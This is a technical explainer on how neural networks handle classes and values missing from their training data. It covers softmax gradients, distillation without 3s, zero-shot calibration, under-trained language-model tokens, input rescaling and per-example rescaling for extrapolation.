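Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. If y is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

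−log q_y = −z_y + log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_10))

The derivative of the last term with respect to z_k is q_k. The term −z_y adds −1 for the correct class only, so the gradient is q_k − 1 for the correct class and q_k for every other class. Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so an example raises the score of its correct class and lowers all the rest. Since no example has the label 3, the gradient for 3 is always positive, and every example lowers its score.

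For a simple case, suppose the classifier ignores the image and has only one adjustable number per class, a bias. All ten biases start at 0, so each digit has a probability of 0.1, and the nine digits in the training data are equally common. The average gradient for the missing digit is 0.1, so with a learning rate of 1 its bias falls to −0.1. Each of the other digits is correct in one example out of nine, which gives it an average gradient of 0.1 − 1/9 = −0.011, and its bias rises to 0.011. After this one step, the probability of the missing digit is

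e^(−0.1) / (e^(−0.1) + 9e^(0.011)) = 0.905 / (0.905 + 9.101) ≈ 0.090

The best constant prediction gives the missing digit a probability of zero, but a softmax reaches zero only if that digit's score is infinitely far below the others. The digit's bias therefore keeps falling, but more and more slowly, because its gradient equals the digit's probability, which is shrinking. In this example, the probability after a large number of steps t is about 0.9/t, or roughly 0.0009 after 1,000 steps.

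In a real network, the score for 3 also depends on the image. It is w·h + b, where h is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, w is the weight vector for 3 and b is its bias. A training step on an image of another digit changes w by −η·q·h and b by −η·q, where η is the learning rate and q is the probability that the network gave to 3. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the score for 3 on any other image, with activations h′, changes by

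−η·q·(h·h′ + 1)

ReLU activations are never negative, so h·h′ can't be negative either. Every training image therefore lowers the score for 3 on every possible image, including images of 3s. In practice the earlier layers change too, which can strengthen or offset this effect.

*MAP* (2024) describes the same process geometrically, with training pushing the missing class's vector away from other classes' images but never pulling it toward images of its own class. It also points out that training never pushes the other classes' vectors away from images of the missing class. If 3 is missing, for instance, the output for 8 is never trained to give a 3 a low score.

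*MAP* is about federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a network on their own data and a server combines the copies. A phone with no photographs of cats will train its copy to give cats a lower score, even if other phones have plenty. *Re-Weighted Softmax Cross-Entropy to Control Forgetting in Federated Learning* (2023) prevents this by weighting each class in the loss by its share of the device's data, so a class with no local examples drops out. *Enhancing the Performance of Global Model by Improving the Adaptability of Local Models in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a correction that a device can't calculate for a class without samples, so for those classes it uses a small fixed value to limit the updates. These methods preserve what the network has learned from other devices about a class. If no device has any 3s, leaving 3 out of the loss only keeps its output weights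 near their random starting values.

### A student that trained without 3s

Raising a missing category's score would be enough to fix it if the low score were the only problem. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes a case where this worked. In distillation, a small student network learns to match the probabilities produced by a larger, trained teacher network. Both networks divide their scores by a temperature T before applying the softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The gradient for the student's class k score is then (q_k − p_k)/T, where q_k and p_k are the student's and teacher's probabilities for that class.

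With ordinary labels, the target probability p_k is zero for every class except the correct one. A teacher gives every class some probability, so the student's score for 3 can rise as well as fall, even on images of other digits. Suppose the teacher gives an image of a 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. At a temperature of 20, these become about 50% and 35% of the probability it gives to 2, so the student learns which 2s look a little like 3s.

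In 2015, Hinton and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A large teacher network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller student network made 146 errors when it trained on labels alone and 74 when it also learned from the teacher. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images and found that most of the student's errors came from a bias for 3 that was much too low.

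| Student trained without 3s | Errors on 1,010 test 3s | Errors on other digits | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 133 | 73 | 206 |
| Bias for 3 raised by 3.5 | 14 | 95 | 109 |

Raising the bias by 3.5 multiplied the odds of 3 relative to each of the other digits by about 33. Accuracy on 3s rose from 86.8% to 98.6%, but errors on the other digits increased by 22.

Hinton and colleagues chose 3.5 because it gave the best overall result on the test set, so 109 errors is the best this correction could achieve on those images, not a fair estimate for new ones. Choosing one number on 10,000 images probably doesn't distort the result much. They also needed labelled 3s to find the number, which is a larger problem. On validation data without 3s, every prediction of 3 is a mistake, so raising the bias could never reduce the number of errors.

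When a class is only under-represented, the sampling rates determine the size of the correction. Elsewhere in the paper, Hinton and colleagues trained networks on data in which some classes were too common. They compensated by raising the score for everything else by the logarithm of the oversampling ratio. For a class with no examples, this ratio is infinite and the formula gives no usable answer.

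Another student, trained only on 7s and 8s, misclassified 47.3% of the test images. A network that could only answer 7 or 8 would get roughly 80% wrong, so the student was already correctly classifying some digits missing from its training images. Lowering the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6, an amount again chosen on the test set, reduced the error to 13.2%.

These results show that the student had features that could distinguish 3s from other digits, and that one badly set number kept it from using most of this ability. They don't show that a classifier trained on ordinary labels would develop the same features. The teacher had trained on thousands of 3s, and its probabilities for images of other digits passed some of that information to the student.

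A later paper, *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020), used even less relevant images. The teacher had trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. A student trained on the teacher's outputs for photographs of house numbers and celebrities' faces reached 75.87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%.

### Unfamiliar digits without a teacher

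Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, trained a network without a teacher on the digits 0 to 4, then examined how it represented all ten digits. They described each image by its tangent features, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to every weight.

They chose these features because of an earlier theorem by Pedro Domingos, which they extend to common optimisers. Like the kernel formula for very wide networks, the theorem expresses what training adds to an image's prediction as a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes its error multiplied by the similarity between its tangent features and the image's, summed over training. So if an image's tangent features don't resemble those of any training example, its prediction gets little useful correction.

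Guo and colleagues used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map, to display the features. Before training, the digits 0 to 4 overlapped. After training, 0 to 4 formed separate clusters, but 5 to 9 did not, not even the 7s, which resemble the familiar 1s. In a related test, they showed the letters M, N, U, V and A to a network trained on digits, which had no outputs for them. The letters' tangent features had uniformly low similarity to those of the digits.

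This suggests that ordinary training doesn't organise missing digits the way it organises familiar ones. But a two-dimensional map can hide differences present in the full set of features, and Guo and colleagues didn't report whether a new classifier could use those features to separate the digits 5 to 9. Their theorem also assumes smooth units, while the image networks they describe use ReLU. Neither they nor Hinton and colleagues ran the most direct test, which would be to train a ten-output classifier on ordinary labels without 3s, make the best possible change to one bias, and count how many 3s it recognises.

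### Digits learned from noise

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report a result that is harder to reconcile with the idea that an output needs examples of its class. They gave a digit classifier, the teacher, three extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained only its ten digit outputs on MNIST. A student that started from the same random weights was then trained on images of pure noise to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. The student classified more than half of the MNIST test images correctly, although it had trained on no digit images or digit labels.

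The student's loss did not include its digit outputs, so it did not push their scores down. The digit outputs' own weights received no gradient and kept their random starting values. All the useful changes must therefore have happened in the hidden layers that the digit outputs share with the three extra outputs.

Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a teacher that is one small training step away from the starting weights it shares with the student. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of derivatives of the matched outputs with respect to the weights, for a given input. The teacher's outputs on that input change by about J·d. If the student reduces its squared difference from the teacher, its own weights change in proportion to Jᵀ·J·d. The dot product of this change with d is the squared length of J·d, which can't be negative. So imitation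 never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's on any input, to this order of approximation.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because the teacher had trained for many steps. But the theorem does depend on the student and teacher sharing starting weights, and the effect disappeared when they didn't. The information about digits still came from a network that had trained on digits. Even so, a student can learn something about a category that is missing from its own training data.

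### Class descriptions in place of examples

A written description can also provide information about a missing category. In zero-shot learning, a model trains on images of some classes (seen classes) and must recognise others (unseen classes) from descriptions alone. A description might list attributes, such as stripes and hooves for a zebra, or consist of numbers derived from how people use the class's name in text. The model learns from the seen classes how images relate to descriptions, then scores each unseen class based on its description.

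Until about 2016, most tests of zero-shot learning allowed only unseen classes as answers. Generalised zero-shot learning allows both seen and unseen classes, as most real uses would require. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues measured how this changes accuracy in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (2016), using 50 kinds of animal, 10 of them unseen, and 200 species of bird, 50 of them unseen. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of two of the methods they tested. SynC builds a classifier for each new class by combining simpler classifiers according to the class's description. ConSE estimates a description from the image and chooses the class that fits it best.

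| Method and images | Unseen classes, only unseen answers allowed | Unseen classes, all answers allowed | Seen classes, all answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynC, animals | 73.4 | 0.4 | 81.0 |
| ConSE, animals | 63.7 | 9.5 | 75.9 |
| SynC, birds | 54.4 | 13.2 | 72.0 |
| ConSE, birds | 35.8 | 1.8 | 69.9 |

SynC could usually tell the unseen animals apart, but it almost never chose one when a seen animal was also a possible answer. Chao and colleagues attribute this to seen classes tending to score higher, because the classifiers for those classes were never trained to reject images of unseen classes. This is the second problem that *MAP* describes. The unseen classes took no part in training, so no gradient had pushed their scores down. Leaving a missing category out of the loss is therefore not enough to make a classifier predict it.

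Some of these unseen classes had appeared in the models' pretraining data. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) found in *Zero-Shot Learning* that most of the unseen animals in the standard test were among the ImageNet classes used to pretrain the image networks. When they chose unseen classes without this overlap, SynC's accuracy on animals, with only unseen classes allowed as answers, fell from 72.2% to 54.0%. Its accuracy on birds, where there was little overlap, hardly changed.

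Chao and colleagues used the standard set of unseen animals and a network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many of those animals, so their 73.4% probably overstates what descriptions alone can do. The overlap makes the 0.4% more striking, because the classifier failed to name even animals that the image network had already trained on.

In the 2017 comparison without the overlap, every method still did much worse on unseen classes when it could choose from all classes, seen and unseen. On animals, ALE, which learns a score for how well an image and a description match, was 16.8% accurate on unseen classes and 76.1% on seen ones. DAP, an older method that predicts each attribute separately, was 0.0% accurate on unseen classes and 88.7% on seen ones.

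### A penalty on seen classes

Chao and colleagues subtract a constant, γ, from the score of every seen class before choosing the highest score. Suppose an image of a zebra scores 5.0 as a horse, a seen class, and 4.2 as a zebra, an unseen one. Subtracting 1 reduces the horse score to 4.0, so the classifier chooses zebra. An image of a horse keeps its correct label if its horse score exceeds all its other scores by more than 1. Hinton and colleagues had used the same kind of correction a year earlier, when they raised the bias for the digit 3 by 3.5. Only differences between scores affect a classifier's choice, so this has the same effect as subtracting 3.5 from the scores of the other nine digits.

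When γ is zero, the predictions don't change, and when it is very large, the classifier predicts only unseen classes. Each value in between gives one accuracy for seen classes and one for unseen classes. Plotting these pairs produces a curve, and the area under it measures how well a method balances the two accuracies across all values of the penalty. In 2016, SynC's area was 0.583 on animals and 0.356 on birds. Two novelty detectors, which first check whether an image belongs to any seen class, reached at most 0.424 on animals and 0.224 on birds.

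A penalty doesn't change how the unseen classes rank against each other, so it can't make up for poor descriptions of them. Chao and colleagues tested this on 2,000 ImageNet classes, half of them unseen. With descriptions derived from the class names, the area under the curve was only 0.04. Replacing each description with the image features of a single example doubled the area to 0.08, and using the average features of 100 examples raised it to 0.25. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled images of all 2,000 classes scored 0.35. Most of the gap between 0.04 and 0.35 therefore came from missing information about the classes.

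Xian and colleagues instead combine the two accuracies into a single number, the harmonic mean. If u is the accuracy on unseen classes and s is the accuracy on seen ones, it is

H = 2us/(u + s)

They prefer H to the ordinary average because high accuracy on seen classes can hide failure on unseen ones. H is never more than twice the smaller accuracy, so a method must do reasonably well on both to score highly.

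| Method | Unseen accuracy, % | Seen accuracy, % | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynC | 8.9 | 87.3 | 48.1 | 16.2 |
| ALE | 16.8 | 76.1 | 46.5 | 27.5 |
| DAP | 0.0 | 88.7 | 44.4 | 0.0 |

The ordinary average puts SynC first and DAP close behind, although DAP recognised essentially no unseen animals.

*Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) found that the harmonic mean rises sharply when researchers apply the penalty. Comparing methods by their harmonic means without the penalty may therefore favour the method whose scores need the least correction, even if another method distinguishes the classes better.

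The penalty also has to be chosen without using the test labels. One solution is to treat some of the seen classes as unseen during validation. Xian and colleagues recommend tuning zero-shot methods on validation classes that are separate from the training classes. For the digits, one could leave the 5s out of training as well as the 3s, find the shift in bias that the 5s need, and apply it to the 3s. This would work only if the two digits need similar shifts.

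### Tokens that language models rarely encounter

A language model is also a classifier. At each step it chooses the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary that may contain tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A separate program, the tokenizer, fixes this vocabulary before training, and developers often build the tokenizer from text other than the model's training data. Some tokens therefore occur rarely or never in that data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), named after one such token, "SolidGoldMagikarp", looks for these tokens in a wide range of models.

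Their method relies on the same gradient that lowers the score for a missing digit. If a token is never the correct answer, each training step changes its output vector by −η·q·h, where h is now the model's last hidden vector at that point in the text. All such tokens receive similar updates away from the model's average output, so their vectors end up pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of tokens they knew to be unused and searched for others pointing the same way. For models that store separate input vectors, they looked for unusually short ones, since many training procedures gradually shrink the vectors of tokens that never appear.

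Land and Bartolo then took the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious and prompted each model to repeat them. They counted a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. In 2024, under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary. For OLMo v1.7, they also tested nearly every other token and found 191 under-trained tokens in total, 175 of which were in the original 2%.

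A mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's is one of the main causes. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer, and only 10 of its 993 suspicious tokens failed the test. OLMo v1.7 used the same tokenizer with different training data, and 178 of its 993 failed. (Land and Bartolo give slightly different counts for OLMo in different places.) A single document can add tokens that rarely appear in the model's training data. In the tokenizer data for the programming model StarCoder2, several Swiss German words came from one file of solutions to a word game.

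The repetition test can't show whether a model fails on an unused token because the token's output score is low or because the model doesn't recognise it in the prompt, since the token's input vector is untrained too. A special marker in the Jamba model comes closer to isolating the effect of the output score. The marker opens a text, so the model often receives it as input, but it is presumably never the correct next token. Its vectors show clear signs of training, yet the highest probability Jamba gave it in the test was about one in 100 million.

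## What rescaling every input by the same constants changes

Most developers rescale the inputs before training. For example, they might convert pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, or subtract the average from each sensor reading. This can make training much faster, so developers may hope it also helps a network produce output values absent from its training data.

A fixed rescaling shifts and divides every input by the same constants, which come from the training data alone so that nothing leaks in from the test data. There are two common versions. Min–max scaling subtracts the smallest training value and divides by the difference between the largest and the smallest. Standardisation subtracts the training mean μ and divides by the training standard deviation σ:

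x′ = (x − μ)/σ

If the sensor's training readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is about 2.89.

| Reading | After min–max scaling | After standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 3.46 |
| 20 | 2 | 5.20 |

Min–max scaling only divides by 10 here, so the gap between 4 and 6 becomes one between 0.4 and 0.6, and a reading of 20 is still twice the largest training reading. Standardisation also moves the zero point, which changes that ratio, but 20 is still above the largest training reading by the width of the training range. Under either method, a test point outside the convex hull of the training inputs stays outside it, and the correct output for a reading of 20 is still 40, which is absent from the training outputs.

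Some code also clips rescaled inputs to the range from 0 to 1. This makes things worse because a reading of 20 becomes identical to a reading of 10, so no network could give them different answers.

### Why the first layer can absorb the constants

A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b before applying its ReLU. Suppose the network receives x′ = (x − m)/c instead of x. If the weights become w′ = cw and the bias becomes b′ = b + w·m, then

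w′·x′ + b′ = w·(x − m) + b + w·m = w·x + b

Adjusting a unit's weights and bias can cancel the rescaling, leaving the unit's sum and everything after it unchanged. The network can therefore compute the same functions from the rescaled inputs as from the raw ones. This also holds when each feature has its own constants, because each weight can be adjusted separately.

Rescaling the inputs does not rule out the wrong rule, because both the correct rule and the wrong one can still be written with ReLUs. If each reading x is divided by 10 to give x′, the correct rule 2·ReLU(x) becomes 20·ReLU(x′). The wrong rule, which stays at 20 for every reading above 10, becomes 20·ReLU(x′) − 20·ReLU(x′ − 1).

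The argument holds only if the first layer has adjustable weights and biases. Without biases, the layer can't compensate for a shift in the inputs. The argument only partly holds for a convolutional network that pads the edges of an image with zeros, because a shift changes the brightness that zero represents.

### Why the trained network still differs

Training can end at a different function even though the set of available functions is the same. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to a unit's sum, and let η be the learning rate. On a raw input x, plain gradient descent changes the weight w by −ηgx and the bias by −ηg. On the rescaled input x/c, it changes the weight w′ by −ηgx/c. But w = w′/c, so in the original units the change is

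change in w = −ηgx/c²

Dividing the inputs by c makes the effective step for the weight smaller by a factor of c² and leaves the step for the bias unchanged. For pixel values divided by 255, c² is 65,025. A single update on a pixel at full brightness changes the unit's sum by a magnitude of 65,026·ηg with raw values and 2·ηg with rescaled ones. A learning rate that suits the rescaled pixels would make training on the raw ones diverge.

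Under plain gradient descent without weight penalties, we can exactly cancel the effect of dividing the inputs by a constant c if we multiply the first layer's starting weights by c and their learning rate by c². After every step, the network trained on rescaled inputs then computes the same function as the one trained on raw inputs, at a reading of 20 as well as at 5. Dividing the inputs by c is therefore equivalent to changing the first layer's starting weights and learning rate. *Batch Normalization Preconditioning for Neural Network Training* (2021) uses a similar equivalence for hidden layers. It derives a transformation of the weights that has the same effect as normalising the hidden activations, and uses it to speed up training without changing the network's architecture.

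The factor is different for Adam, a widely used optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Dividing the inputs by c shrinks the gradient and the estimate equally, so the step in w′ hardly changes, and the effective step in w is smaller by c instead of c². For pixels that is 255. (Adam also adds a tiny constant to the divisor, which shrinks the steps further if the gradients are close to that constant in size.)

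Starting weights matter too, because developers usually draw them from the same distribution whatever the units of the input. A ReLU unit with one input bends where its sum crosses zero, at x = −b/w. Suppose w and b both start as random numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1. The bends then start in these places:

| Location of the bend, in original readings | Raw readings | Readings divided by 10 |
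|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | 47.5% | 25% |
| Above 10 | 2.5% | 25% |

Half of the units with bends above 10 output zero for every training reading. In a network with one hidden layer, their gradients are also zero, so plain gradient descent never changes them. They switch on only in the tail, where they add slopes that depend only on their random starting weights. Rocha and colleagues wrote in 2026 that data improves the fit of a ReLU network by positioning its pieces, and that nothing positions them beyond the data. Dividing the readings by 10 can therefore change the predictions at 20 without changing the training loss, but there's no reason to expect it to improve them.

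Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, depends on the units more directly. A slope of 2 needs a weight of 2 on raw readings and a weight of 20 on readings divided by 10, so the penalty on the same function is 100 times larger. If the simplest model, wx with no bias, is trained to minimise the mean squared error plus 0.1w², the best slope on raw readings is 1.994, which predicts 39.9 at a reading of 20. With the readings divided by 10, the best slope is 1.54 in the original units, which predicts 30.8 at the same point. The validation score would also fall in this case, and a smaller penalty would fix both the score and the prediction.

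### Uncentred and unequal inputs

*Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), the usual reference for rescaling inputs, recommends inputs with means near zero and similar spreads. The reason is easiest to follow in a model with one weight and one bias, wx + b, trained on half the mean squared error.

The loss is a bowl over the two parameters, and its curvature is given by the matrix

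[ mean of x², mean of x ; mean of x, 1 ]

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the curvatures along the bowl's two main directions. In a direction with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, since training diverges if ηλ exceeds 2, and the flattest direction then determines how long training takes. If η is one over the largest curvature, the sensor data gives these results:

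| Input | Largest curvature ÷ smallest | Steps to cut the slowest error to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | 139 | 640 |
| Min–max scaling | 19 | 87 |
| Standardisation | 1 | 1 |

The last row is a special case that *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces* described in 1990, in which all the curvatures are equal and gradient descent can reach the solution in one step. Min–max scaling is slower because its inputs are all positive, so the best bias depends on the current weight. Scaling only affects how quickly training reaches the solution; every version ends at the same line, y = 2x, and predicts 40 at a reading of 20.

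Le Cun and colleagues also explain the trouble with positive inputs by looking at the update from a single example. The gradient for each weight of a unit is g times that weight's input, so if every input is positive, the unit's weights all increase or all decrease together. The weights have to zigzag for one to end up higher and another lower.

Unequal scales cause a similar delay. If one feature runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 1,000, their curvatures differ by a factor of a million, and a learning rate that is safe for the second is far too small for the first. Dividing both by the same number doesn't help, so each feature needs its own constants. These also change the features' relative sizes, which can affect how much the network relies on each. Rescaling can't remove correlations between features, however. With two standardised sensors that have a correlation of 0.99, the largest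 curvature is still 199 times the smallest.

The theory for deep networks is less clear-cut, and current practice still rests largely on experience. In *Nonparametric estimation of conditional probability distributions using a generative approach*, Franco and Tedesco (2025) recommend standardising both inputs and targets for their networks, and call the evidence for this purely empirical.

### Straight and smooth joins

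The starting scale of the weights can also affect the shape of the function between training points. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied networks with one input and one hidden layer. Let w be a unit's input weight, b its bias and v its output weight. They proved that, in training with infinitesimally small steps, the quantity

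v² − w² − b²

never changes for any unit. Its starting value therefore has a lasting effect on how the unit learns.

If the first layer's weights start much larger than the second's, training mostly changes the output weights, and the bends stay where they started. With enough units and suitable starting weights, the network joins the training points with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. If the second layer's weights start much larger, the bends move and gather at training points, and the network joins the points with straight lines. In the 2019 experiments, changing this balance turned the networks' fits to a sine wave from smooth to visibly kinked.

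Both kinds of join have zero training loss, but they produce different values where there is no data. The values below are idealised. In the first two rows, the training data is dense on both sides of a gap between 4 and 6. In the third, the training readings are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and both functions continue in a straight line from the last reading.

| Target | Test reading | Correct answer | Straight join | Smooth join |
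|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x² | 5 | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| Rises to 8 at a reading of 4, stays there until 6, then falls at the same rate | 5 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| y = x² | 20 | 400 | 280 | 288 |

Neither shape is better in general. Williams and colleagues also found no clear advantage for either in their one-dimensional setting. In this example, the choice hardly matters in the tail because both predictions are more than 100 too low.

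Williams and colleagues varied the starting weights rather than the scale of the inputs. The two changes aren't quite equivalent, because dividing the inputs by c also slows the first layer's learning by a factor of c². Input scale still matters in the smooth case of their theory, where training favours functions with little curvature but penalises curvature less where more bends start. With the random weights described above and raw readings, the starting bends are a hundred times sparser around a reading of 10 than around a reading of 1. Dividing the readings by 10 spreads the bends evenly over the training range. The same data can therefore produce somewhat different curves in a gap, even if both fit every training point. The theory doesn't cover deep networks with many inputs, and the size of the effect there is an open question.

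### Inputs that pass through a fixed function first

The first layer's weights can't compensate for a rescaling constant if a fixed non-linear function is applied to the inputs first. A Fourier feature mapping, for example, replaces each input x with cos(2πfx) and sin(2πfx) for a set of frequencies f. Dividing x by c is equivalent to dividing every frequency by c, and the weights after the mapping can't undo that change.

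Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* that the scale of the Fourier features' frequencies strongly affects test error. They trained networks on 32 points of a one-dimensional signal and tested them on points in between. As they gave more weight to high frequencies, the training loss kept falling, but the test error was lowest at a middle setting. If the frequencies are too low, the network learns fine detail very slowly, and if they are too high, it adds detail between the training points that isn't in the signal. When they drew the frequencies at random, the standard deviation alone predicted the test error, whatever the shape of the distribution.

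In another 2020 experiment, training could adjust the frequencies as well as the weights. The frequencies barely moved from their starting values, and the results didn't improve. So even if a network could undo a bad scale in principle, gradient descent may not do it.

All of these test points lie among the training points, so they measure how a network fills narrow gaps. In a tail, Fourier features can make a network repeat predictions from inside the training range. Suppose the sensor network receives only cos(2πx/12) and sin(2πx/12). These repeat every 12 readings, so a reading of 15 has the same features as a reading of 3, and a network that fits the training data predicts 6 instead of 30. Dividing by 40 instead of 12 gives the two readings different features, but the network then has to extrapolate to feature values absent from the training data.

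*Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025) rescales each input to a number below 1 and gives the network its binary digits. The first digit is 1 if the number is at least 0.5, the second shows whether to add 0.25, and so on. The network can learn what a digit means only if both of its values appear in the training data, so the rescaling constant must put the largest training input above 0.5. The paper suggests at least 0.7.

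Since the code ends at 1, the divisor sets the largest input the network can receive. For ten years of data and a forecast two years ahead, the paper recommends dividing by twelve years. For the sensor, the 0.7 guideline allows a divisor of up to 14.3, and the strict limit is just under 20. With a divisor of 25, the first digit would be 0 in every training example, so the network would have no evidence about what a 1 there means.

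In this case, a fixed constant affects how far beyond its training inputs a network can extrapolate. But the method is for periodic functions, whose outputs repeat, so the correct outputs beyond that range are mostly values that training already covered. This result isn't evidence that dividing the inputs by a constant can make a network produce output values absent from its training data.

### Embedding scale and the stopping point

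Language tasks provide the clearest evidence that scale can change results on unfamiliar data while validation scores stay the same. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds a second list that marks the word's position. If the numbers in one list are much larger than those in the other, the sum mostly reflects the list with the larger numbers.

*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) compared three ways of setting the balance between word and position embeddings. The standard method starts with small word embeddings and multiplies them by √d, where d is the number of entries in each embedding. The second starts with larger word embeddings and scales nothing. The third divides the position embeddings by √d. The paper tested all three on COGS and on part of PCFG. In COGS, a network translates English sentences into logical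 formulas, and the test set contains new combinations of familiar parts. In the part of PCFG used, the network trains on short sequences of list operations and is tested on longer ones. The table gives mean accuracies with standard deviations over five runs.

| Task and scaling | Ordinary validation data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, word embeddings scaled up | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.78 ± 0.03 |
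| COGS, no scaling | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |
| COGS, position embeddings scaled down | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.80 ± 0.00 |
| PCFG, word embeddings scaled up | 0.92 ± 0.07 | 0.47 ± 0.27 |
| PCFG, no scaling | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.02 |
| PCFG, position embeddings scaled down | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.65 ± 0.03 |

On COGS, the three versions had the same perfect validation accuracy but differed by up to 18 percentage points on new combinations. On PCFG, the version with the highest validation accuracy wasn't the best on longer sequences, although the difference is within the variation between runs. Scaling up the word embeddings gave worse results than no scaling on one task and better results on the other, so it would be hard to pick a scale from general principles.

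When training stopped mattered even more. Earlier work on COGS had used early stopping, which ends training once the validation score stops improving, and reported 35% accuracy on the new combinations. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 65%. Changing the embedding scale, fixing the learning rate and removing label smoothing (which softens the training targets) raised it to 81%. Validation accuracy reaches nearly 100% early in training, so it is almost useless for deciding when to stop. In the original setup, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy on new combinations to 2.5%.

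These comparisons don't isolate the scale completely. The three methods also draw the starting word embeddings from different distributions, and they change the relative size of two parts of the input instead of dividing everything by one number. The researchers had no separate validation set of unfamiliar examples, so they compared the versions on the test set. The outputs are also new arrangements of familiar symbols rather than values absent from the training data. Still, the starting scale made a large difference to the result, even though word embeddings are trainable and a network could in principle reach any of these balances from any starting point.

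### What a better validation score implies

Experiments that change only the input scale and measure the error outside the training range are hard to find, even in 2025 and 2026. A fair experiment would need to tune the learning rate and weight decay separately for each scale; otherwise it would partly compare good settings with bad ones.

Suppose a developer standardises the sensor's readings and the validation R² rises from 0.90 to 0.98. The network could already compute the better function from the raw readings, so training probably went better. It may have converged sooner or started from more suitable weights, or the right slope may have incurred a smaller penalty. Predictions in the tail may also improve, since a network that has learned a slope close to 2 has a better chance of predicting 40 at a reading of 20 than one that has learned 1.5. But a network that levels off just above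 10 could also score 0.98, so the developer still has to test readings above 10.

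## Rescaling that lets predictions leave the training range

Dividing every input by the same constant keeps a reading of 20 twice as large as a reading of 10. Per-example rescaling removes that difference by dividing each input by its own measured size. If the program then multiplies the network's output by that size, its predictions can be correct far outside the training range.

### The largest of three numbers

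Suppose a network is trained to output the largest of three numbers, and no number in its training data exceeds 10. Given (30, 12, 18), a preprocessing step divides all three numbers by the largest, 30, so the network receives (1, 0.4, 0.6). The network returns 1, and multiplying by 30 gives 30, three times the largest possible training target. The network received the same input during training if the data included (10, 4, 6), because dividing those numbers by 10 also gives (1, 0.4, 0.6).

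Dividing the inputs by the largest number makes the network's task trivial, because the correct output before multiplying back is always 1. Dividing by their sum leaves the network something to learn. For example, the inputs (30, 12, 18) sum to 60, so the network receives (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and has to return 0.5. Multiplying that by 60 gives 30, the largest input.

The method works because the task obeys a scale rule:

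f(sx) = s^k f(x) for every s above zero

For the largest of three numbers, k = 1, because tripling the numbers triples the answer.

To see why the method needs this rule, let m(x) be the measured size of an input, where m(sx) = s·m(x). The sum and the largest number both have this property. If g is the function the network computes, the final prediction is

p(x) = m(x)^k · g(x/m(x))

Multiplying the input by s gives

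p(sx) = s^k m(x)^k · g(sx/(s·m(x))) = s^k p(x)

The predictions therefore obey the scale rule whatever the network's weights are. If the correct function breaks the rule between x and sx, the predictions can't be right at both. If the correct function obeys the rule, then f(x) = m(x)^k f(x/m(x)), so a network that is right on the rescaled inputs is right for inputs of every size.

Multiplying the network's output back to the original scale also multiplies its error, so the percentage error stays the same. If k = 1 and the size is 30, an error of 0.01 in the network's output becomes an error of 0.3 in the final answer.

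Rescaling works only if the rescaled input resembles the training inputs and a correct rule converts the network's output back to the original scale. The triple (30, 0.1, 0.1) could fail the first condition because it becomes about (1, 0.003, 0.003), and training may not have included any triple with one number so much larger than the others.

### Tasks that break the rule

The table shows what happens when a network that is right on (10, 4, 6) then receives (30, 12, 18). The program divides the inputs by the largest of them and multiplies the network's answer by that same number.

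| Task | Correct for (10, 4, 6) | Correct for (30, 12, 18) | Prediction for (30, 12, 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Product of the first two | 40 | 360 | 120 |
| Largest number plus 5 | 15 | 35 | 45 |
| Is any number above 20? | No | Yes | No |

The program fails on the product only because it used the wrong power. Tripling both numbers multiplies their product by nine, so k is 2 and the program should multiply back by the square of the size.

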